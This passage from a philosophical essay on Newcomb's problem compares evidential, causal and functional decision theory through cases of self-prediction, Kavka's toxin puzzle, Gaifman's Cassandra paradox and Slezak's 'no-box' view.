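| The chooser may be a simulation that cares about the real chooser | One box | One box | One box |
| The chooser may be a simulation that cares only about itself | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| A gene influences both forecast and choice, and she doesn't know which variant she has | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |

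The last row is one reason MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, says that FDT fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. If a record shows that a predictor is 99 per cent accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, that is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. A follower of FDT also has to know how the predictor makes its forecasts.

### When do two processes count as the same?

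MacAskill's deeper objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. People can interpret the physical states of a computer or a brain in many ways. If two systems run the same algorithm under one interpretation and different algorithms under another, FDT gives no definite advice until someone picks an interpretation.

An exact duplicate of the chooser has the same outputs and goes through the same steps, so it doesn't show which of these makes two decision processes the same. Suppose instead that the predictor uses a long table listing the chooser's answer to every problem she might face. The table gives the same outputs as her deliberation without any of the same steps. If matching outputs are enough, the table counts as her decision process even though it involves no deliberation. But if the steps must match, a simulation that skips a few unnecessary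 ones may not count, even though its forecasts are just as good.

Whether two people share a decision process also depends on how finely the process is described. If the chooser's process is described as "compare the payoffs and pick the larger", she shares it with millions of strangers, and FDT would have her cooperate with all of them. If it is described neuron by neuron, she may not share it even with a twin whose brain is in a slightly different state, and FDT would have her cooperate with nobody.

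MacAskill adds that FDT makes the right choice depend on arbitrarily small changes in the world. A series of predictors, all 99 per cent accurate, could start with one that runs a full simulation of the chooser. Each later predictor would replace one more small part of the simulation with a statistical rule based on other people, until the last used only the rule. If FDT recommends one-boxing against the first predictor and two-boxing against the last, its advice has to change somewhere in the series because of one small replacement. EDT recommends one-boxing throughout.

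Every theory has a threshold at which its advice changes, as a defender can point out. EDT's is an accuracy of 0.5005, where the two options are worth almost the same to a follower of EDT, so a slight error about the accuracy costs her very little. Under FDT, however, if sameness is all or nothing, changing one part can change the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The obvious repair is to allow for uncertainty about whether the predictor and the chooser are the same. Let h be the chooser's credence that the forecast depends on her decision function, and assume that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to her choice. By the same calculation as in Weber's game, she should one-box when h is above 0.001. The advice to her would then change at a point where the two options are nearly equal in value.

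This works well if she is unsure about a fact, such as whether the predictor runs a simulation or reads a gene. It doesn't answer MacAskill, because if no fact settles whether two processes are the same, h isn't the probability of anything. A record of a thousand matching choices wouldn't supply that fact, since the table would also have matched her every time.

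## What happens when one person makes both the prediction and the choice?

On Monday a woman writes down whether she will take one box or both on Friday. A sponsor reads her prediction and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she wrote "one", or leaves it empty if she wrote "both". She then makes her choice on Friday. The money has to come from someone else, because if she filled the box herself, she could only win back her own savings.

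The chooser differs from a duplicate in another room because four days have passed and she may remember what she did as the predictor. What she should do depends on what she remembers and on whether the sponsor will accept a forecast she doesn't believe.

### She remembers the forecast

If she remembers what she wrote, she knows what the opaque box contains. Followers of EDT and of CDT then take both boxes, as in Arntzenius's transparent version. She can foresee this on Monday, so her honest forecast is "both", the sponsor leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000.

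A follower of FDT, who would still take one box, can honestly write "one" and collect $1,000,000.

A small bonus would help the others. Suppose the sponsor also pays $2,000 for a correct forecast. If she wrote "one", then on Friday one-boxing brings $1,002,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she one-boxes. If she wrote "both", two-boxing brings $3,000 and one-boxing nothing, so she two-boxes. Either forecast will come true, so she can honestly write "one" and collect $1,002,000. Any bonus above $1,000 has this effect.

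### She has forgotten the forecast

Now suppose a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Her best clue to what is in the box is how she reasons now. If she reasons her way to one-boxing on Friday, she probably did the same on Monday, when she asked herself what she would do.

Let *a* be the probability that she reasons the same way on both days, and assume that otherwise the forecast is independent of her choice. By the same calculation as in Weber's game, EDT favours one-boxing when *a* is above 0.001. Few people change enough in four days to bring *a* below that. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever *a* is, and if she already followed CDT on Monday, she wrote "both" and finds the box empty.

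EDT's case for one box is more fragile than it looks, because the drug has to erase more than her memory of the forecast. If she still remembers being a convinced one-boxer for years, she can infer that she wrote "one" and that the box is full, and EDT then recommends taking both. But she could have foreseen that inference on Monday, in which case she wrote "both". EDT recommends one box only while she is unsure what she concluded on Monday and can find out only by reaching a conclusion now. This is a version of the tickle defence in which her memory of her own opinions replaces the craving.

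### One plan for both days

She could also settle the forecast and the choice together on Monday. She has four plans:

| Monday's forecast | Friday's choice | Payoff | Can she believe the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| One | Both | $1,001,000 | No |
| Both | One | $0 | No |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | Yes |

If she could lie to the sponsor, she could write "one", take both boxes, and collect $1,001,000. Because her prediction must be sincere, her best remaining plan is to write "one" and take one box. But to write that sincerely on Monday, she has to believe that she will leave $1,000 behind on Friday, when she will know that the box is full and that leaving the money gains her nothing.

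*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes the same difficulty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if she has it, the money reaches her bank account by ten in the morning. She is then free to change her mind. The contract forbids hypnosis, forgetting, and outside incentives such as a legal penalty for not drinking.

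By the afternoon she will know whether the billionaire has paid her, and drinking can't affect that. She will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She can see this at midnight, so she can't intend to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control, because reasons for acting constrain them as evidence constrains beliefs. He allows one exception, for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves.

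Kavka's character remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for a track record, hoping that earlier players won when and only when they drank the toxin. Her nephew, a private investigator, finds that she is the first to get the offer. In Kavka's alternative ending, past winners drank less often than past losers. Even a better record would not have given her a reason to drink in the afternoon, since by then she could have checked her bank balance to see whether she had won.

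In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the model's optimal action is irrational and therefore useless to a rational player.

A sincere forecast is somewhat easier to form than an intention, because it needs only evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) notes that deciding, like predicting, gives a person a view of her future, but that this view rests on her reasons for acting. In its example, neuroscientists have implanted a chip in a volunteer that controls her thoughts. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will walk, but she has not decided to.

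With a chip like that, the woman could sincerely write "one" without intending anything. Without the chip, she would need evidence about her habits. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall. He agrees that other uses of the money would be better, and says that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about a matter that is his to decide. The woman has a similar problem on Friday, because although her habits may have justified the forecast, they give her no reason to leave the $1,000.

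### What her record measures

Suppose she has played 100 times with her memory intact, and her sponsor never checked her sincerity:

| Monday's forecast | She one-boxed | She two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| One (box full) | 4 | 6 |
| Both (box empty) | 0 | 90 |

She was right 94 times out of 100. The track-record argument needs separate figures for one-boxing and two-boxing. Her forecast was right all four times she one-boxed and 90 of the 96 times (94 per cent) she two-boxed. An ordinary predictor with those figures would easily pass EDT's threshold of 0.5005.

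Yet when she forecast one-boxing, she followed through only four times in ten. That is the rate that matters when she makes her forecast next Monday, and it is low enough that, if she is honest, she should write "both". On Friday her record doesn't matter, because she knows what is in the box.

An ordinary predictor's accuracy is a sign of insight into the chooser. When the chooser predicts her own choices, her accuracy measures how consistently she sticks to her predictions, since she can make any forecast she remembers true by doing what she wrote, or false by doing something else. She could have a perfect record without any self-knowledge if she always did what she had written. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical character with the opposite habit, Bob, who is very good at predicting his own actions but also inclined to do the opposite of what he finally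 predicts. He can't succeed at both, by the same diagonal argument that applied to every program.

Whether she carries out a forecast also depends on what she has to give up to do so. Her 90 correct forecasts of two-boxing are weak evidence that she sticks to her forecasts, because two-boxing brought her an extra $1,000 each time. A long record of correctly forecasting her route to work would be no better. To learn whether she would give up $1,000 to carry out a forecast, she has to look at the ten times when carrying it out required that.

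If the drug had wiped out her memory before each Friday, she couldn't have aimed to make her forecasts come true. A good record in the same table would instead show that she tends to reach the same conclusion on different days. That is the sort of evidence she needs to estimate *a*, unless the matches come simply from her nearly always two-boxing.

### Can she predict a choice while making it?

While she deliberates on Friday, she might ask how likely she is to take one box. Like Levi, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that she should not assign any probability to an option while she is deciding whether to take it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis. A weak thesis forbids only probabilities of zero and one.

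Spohn's argument starts from the idea that people's probabilities show in the bets they accept. Someone who thinks rain 30 per cent likely should pay up to $30 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains. As Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument, there is no such price for one's own acts. Take a follower of CDT, who thinks two-boxing better by $1,000, and offer her tickets that pay if she one-boxes:

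- One ticket costs $9,000 and pays $11,000. Her gain of $2,000 would outweigh the loss of the second box, so she buys the ticket and one-boxes.
- Another costs $100 and pays $1,000. Her gain would be only $900, so she declines the ticket and takes both boxes.

An observer should buy the expensive ticket only if he is at least 82 per cent sure that she will one-box, and the cheap one if he is more than 10 per cent sure. She does the reverse because she goes by the size of the gain, so we can't infer a probability from her bets.

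Levi considers a chooser who can bet on the option she already prefers. If she prefers two-boxing, she can buy a ticket that pays if she two-boxes, and then two-box, so any price below the prize is worth paying. If her probabilities match her betting rates, she must therefore be certain that she will two-box. One-boxing is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so there are no options left to compare using a theory of choice. Levi claims that a deliberator can't use probabilities for her own options to calculate expected values, so these probabilities are useless to her, but he doesn't claim that having them is incoherent.

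He draws a conclusion about Newcomb's problem. He takes a good predictor to be one whose forecasts make the forecast choice probable, so that the chance of one-boxing is, say, 0.9 given a forecast of one-boxing and 0.1 given a forecast of two-boxing. EDT needs the probabilities the other way round, from the choice to the forecast. To get them, the chooser has to say how likely each forecast is, and this also fixes how likely she is to make each choice:

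| Chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing | Chance that she one-boxes | Chance of a full box if she one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.083 |

If she isn't allowed to use the middle column, she can't derive the last column from it. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem and can't be used to test CDT against its rivals.

But a record that counts one-boxers and two-boxers separately already gives her the probabilities that EDT needs. Rabinowicz, who also thinks that EDT can do without probabilities for acts, warns that if she knows the conditional probabilities in both directions, they jointly determine the probability of the act. For example, the table for the woman with 100 past games gives both sets of figures, which imply that she one-boxes 4 per cent of the time.

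Her case also raises a difficulty for the strong thesis. Levi allows a person to assign probabilities to her *future* choices, so on Monday she may well think she has a 4 per cent chance of one-boxing on Friday. On Friday she remembers the same evidence, but the thesis requires her to give up the estimate. Rabinowicz asks how this could happen and suggests, on behalf of the thesis, that she may still be able to use the estimate as an observer of herself, but not as a deliberator. He himself thinks a person can predict her own choice while deliberating about it.

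He also objects that, in Levi's bet, a woman who is willing to buy the ticket and two-box may not be willing to buy the ticket by itself if she has any doubt that she will then two-box. Levi answers that, in his example, buying the ticket and two-boxing is a single option within her control, so there is no room for doubt. This seems right if she buys the ticket and two-boxes at one sitting, but it doesn't apply if she buys the ticket on Monday and can't make the choice until Friday.

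The philosopher James Joyce rejects the thesis altogether in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He argues that it relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that any plausible account of agency must allow people to form beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. He also denies that CDT forces anyone to predict her own acts. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggests uses for probabilities about one's own acts.

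Liu and Price think the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is essentially about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they explain that the thesis holds if credence is defined through bets, as Frank Ramsey defined it, but fails under a trivial extension of that model. On their reading, Joyce uses "belief", "prediction" and "intention" differently from his opponents. If they are right, both sides could say that the woman on Friday can know how people like her usually choose, but can't treat that knowledge as settling the choice she still has to make.

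### Deliberation as a process

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that deliberators can assign probabilities to their own acts, and asks how those probabilities change as they think. He starts from a model by Brian Skyrms in which the chooser becomes more confident that she will take whichever option EDT currently favours. As she nears certainty about her choice, she learns less about the box from her act, because by then she already knows her own beliefs and desires.

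Skyrms found that the chooser may get stuck before reaching the certainty of two-boxing that the tickle defence predicts. Suppose, for example, that p is her probability of two-boxing, and that one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 3.2 × p × (1 − p) compared with two-boxing. This difference is 0.8 when p is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either choice. Under EDT, the two choices are equally good when the difference is 0.001, which happens when p is about 0.0003. A chooser who starts out undecided moves towards one-boxing and stops at that point, 99.97 per cent sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only a chooser who starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of two-boxing becomes certain of it.

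Huttegger thinks the chooser has stopped deliberating too soon. Her two options are tied in value, but her act is still evidence about what is in the box, so she can learn more by examining her own attitudes. In his model she keeps reflecting, and the evidential link keeps shrinking even when the options tie. Suppose the link starts at 0.8 and halves with every round of reflection. After ten rounds it is below 0.001, and EDT favours two-boxing. A chooser who was at first drawn to one box becomes certain that she will take both.

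He limits this result to people who act "with integrity", meaning that their choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. Someone may find that her act remains evidence however long she thinks if she suspects that hidden factors sway her choice, or if she believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides.

That last belief is reasonable about a superior being, but the woman who has forgotten her forecast made it herself, with the same access to her own mind that she has now. She could have had an advantage on Monday only if she knew something then that she no longer knows, such as the result of a brain scan. If she had no such advantage and acts with integrity, enough reflection on Friday should lead her to two-box even under EDT. If she foresaw this on Monday, the opaque box is empty. Her initial value of *a* was her estimate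 before reflection, and under Huttegger's model she has a reason not to act on it at once.

### Circular reasons and Cassandra's advice

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, allows a person's reasons for choosing an option to refer to the option and its consequences, but not to her own choosing of it. He makes an exception for signalling, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come. Her reasons may also refer to other people's choices and to her own past and future ones.

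In Gaifman's simplest example, Adam can take one box for $10 or two boxes for $20. A perfectly reliable person has promised him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. If he takes either option to get the bonus, he is acting rationally, so he doesn't get it. Gaifman compares the promise to the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false." Adam can't use the bonus as a reason, because whether he earns it depends on his reasons. He should ignore the promise and take the $20.

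In the paradox of Cassandra, Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it within weeks with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. If Eve heeds the warning and refuses, she makes the second prediction false, which damages the record that made the warning worth heeding.

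Gaifman gives numbers:

| | Clive pays in full | Clive repays without interest | Clive doesn't repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Eve | 13 | 7 | −16 |
| Eve's own probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cassandra's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Not lending is worth 0. Eve averages the two sets of probabilities, with a weight on Cassandra's that depends on Cassandra's record. At a weight of 0.8, lending is worth −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra wrong about her. If this lowers the weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending makes Cassandra right and raises the weight above 0.8, which makes refusing the better choice again, so Eve will regret whatever she does.

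The loop arises only when Cassandra's record is short. With these numbers, lending and refusing are equally good when her weight is about 0.73. Suppose her weight is her success rate. If she has been right 8 times in 10, one failure lowers the rate to 8/11, or 0.727, and the loop arises. If she has been right 80 times in 100, one failure lowers the rate only to 0.792, and Eve should refuse the loan at either rate.

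Gaifman's solution doesn't depend on the length of the record. Eve can't use Cassandra's expertise to guide her choice while also using that choice as evidence about Cassandra's expertise. Eve should therefore leave the second prediction out of her deliberation, heed the warning and refuse the loan. Cassandra's failure goes into her record afterwards and can affect later decisions.

He derives Levi's and Spohn's conclusions from the same restriction. An estimate of how likely Eve is to choose something refers to her choosing it, so it can't be among her reasons.

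The woman with the boxes is both Cassandra and Eve. On Friday she might think, "My forecasts about myself are nearly always right, and I wrote 'one', so I should one-box." Gaifman's restriction rules out this reasoning because it uses a forecast of her choice as a reason for the choice. But she may still use the work she did on Monday. Gaifman describes someone who calculates slowly but reliably, and whose faster friend, knowing her estimates and preferences, tells her, "I know you'll choose A". She may choose A without finishing her own calculation, because she has already decided to do whatever it favours and is using her friend as a computer. The woman with the boxes can use a note from Monday in the same way, provided Monday's calculation was about what she should do on Friday. She may also keep to her forecast so that she can trust herself on later Mondays, since the restriction lets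 her consider her future choices.

### Gaifman's answer to Newcomb's problem

Gaifman requires that a person's choice be probabilistically independent of anything she judges it has no bearing on. This restriction might seem to support two-boxers, because if she judges that her choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, EDT's argument for one-boxing is circular.

Gaifman nevertheless recommends one box. He first discards the perfect predictor, because the problem doesn't need one and a prediction of one's choice can't be a reason for making that choice. In his version, Eve has played many times and watched others play. Nearly always, those who took one box found the large prize and those who took both did not. Gaifman thinks that, given this record, she can no longer say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find. He sees a conflict between causality, by which the contents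 are fixed, and agency, by which she can do something about the outcome, and he concludes that "agency wins".

Lewis said that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Gaifman replies that nature may discriminate against intelligent people in ways they can do nothing about, but that anybody can take one box. He compares Lewis to someone who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100, still bets on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical, and blames nature for his losses.

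The comparison is unfair to two-boxers, because a two-boxer who expects an empty box has learned from the record, unlike the gambler, who hasn't learned from the tosses. She denies only that the expectation gives her a reason to leave the second box behind. Gaifman uses the evidence to determine what a choice has a bearing on, which gives "bearing" the evidential sense that causalists reject.

His argument also applies, in a limited way, to the woman and her sponsor. He grants that Eve should take both boxes if she knows whether the large prize is there, so he would have the woman take both whenever she remembers her forecast. If she has forgotten it, he would want evidence that her conclusions on the two days are correlated. Likeness isn't enough for him, since two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently. Coins are a poor model if she follows the same argument to the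 same conclusion each time, but a better one if she is so evenly torn that her conclusion depends on her mood. She may need a record of many forgotten Monday forecasts to learn which describes her.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself

Some philosophers think that Newcomb's problem has no right answer. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls this the "no-box" view. He argues that the predictor is only a mirror of the chooser's own deliberation, so the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself. On his account, it has this form:

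1. I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts.
2. The predictor predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

This is a contradiction like the one in the Liar paradox. According to Slezak, it explains why people go back and forth between taking one box and taking both, and why decades of work on causes and probabilities have not settled the matter.

Slezak finds related ideas in earlier work. Roy Sorensen (1987) identified an instability in the choice, and Graham Priest (2002) identified a "rational dilemma". Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson (2003) argued that the problem contains a hidden endless regress, so a full statement of it would be infinitely long and nobody could understand it. Slezak accepts the regress but thinks it is a symptom of a circularity that people can understand. He also reports that Richard Jeffrey, late in life, stopped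 regarding Newcomb problems as genuine decisions and compared them to Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously and ends where it began.

The best reply is that step 1 is not part of Newcomb's problem, which doesn't require anyone to defy the predictor. Two-boxers want both boxes whatever the prediction was, so expecting the predictor to have foreseen their choice gives them no reason to change it. A follower of EDT prefers to take only the opaque box as long as her choice remains good evidence about its contents, so her position is stable too. The wavering Slezak describes happens to people who accept one argument and then the other, which shows that they are undecided but not that the problem is contradictory.

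A variant in Slezak (1998), *Rational Decision Theory*, makes the difference plain. A predictor puts a million dollars in box X if it expects the chooser to take Y, and in Y if it expects her to take X. He thinks this has the same logical form as the original, with the distractions removed. But compare the better choice for each prediction:

| The predictor expected | Better choice in Newcomb's problem | Better choice in Slezak's variant |
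|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, or X | Both boxes | Y |
| Two-boxing, or Y | Both boxes | X |

In Newcomb's problem, the better choice is the same whichever prediction was made, but in the variant, each conclusion about what to do is a reason to do the opposite. Even so, the variant may have a right answer, which is to toss a coin if the rules allow it. Against a predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time, X and Y are each worth $50,000 under EDT, while tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee is worth $500,000.

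The regress objection has a similar answer. A predictor need not reproduce the chooser's thoughts about the predictor. It can do much better than chance by using her birthplace and the philosophy courses she has taken, without any description of her deliberation, and that accuracy is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) answers Jeffrey by arguing that a deliberator's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. She can therefore create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and that they count against EDT. The freedom he describes covers acts that are immediately available, so it would not help the woman on Monday, who has to believe something about Friday.

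Slezak also insists that the link between choice and contents is occult, and that anyone who supplies a cause for it is no longer discussing Newcomb's problem. The forgetful woman is a counterexample. The same settled opinions lead her to write the forecast on Monday and to reach the same conclusion on Friday, so the link has an ordinary cause. Slezak himself proposes an experiment that would also give it one. Electrodes on a subject's scalp would detect the brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by about 400 milliseconds, and a computer would fill the box in that interval. The experiment would need a signal that shows which option the subject will choose, not just that the subject is about to act.

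His formula does fit a woman who is determined on Friday to do the opposite of whatever she remembers writing. She can't make a sincere forecast on Monday, because she would expect to do the opposite of whatever she wrote. Her choice on Friday is still no harder than before, because she knows what is in the opaque box. She should take both boxes unless she values defiance at more than $1,000.
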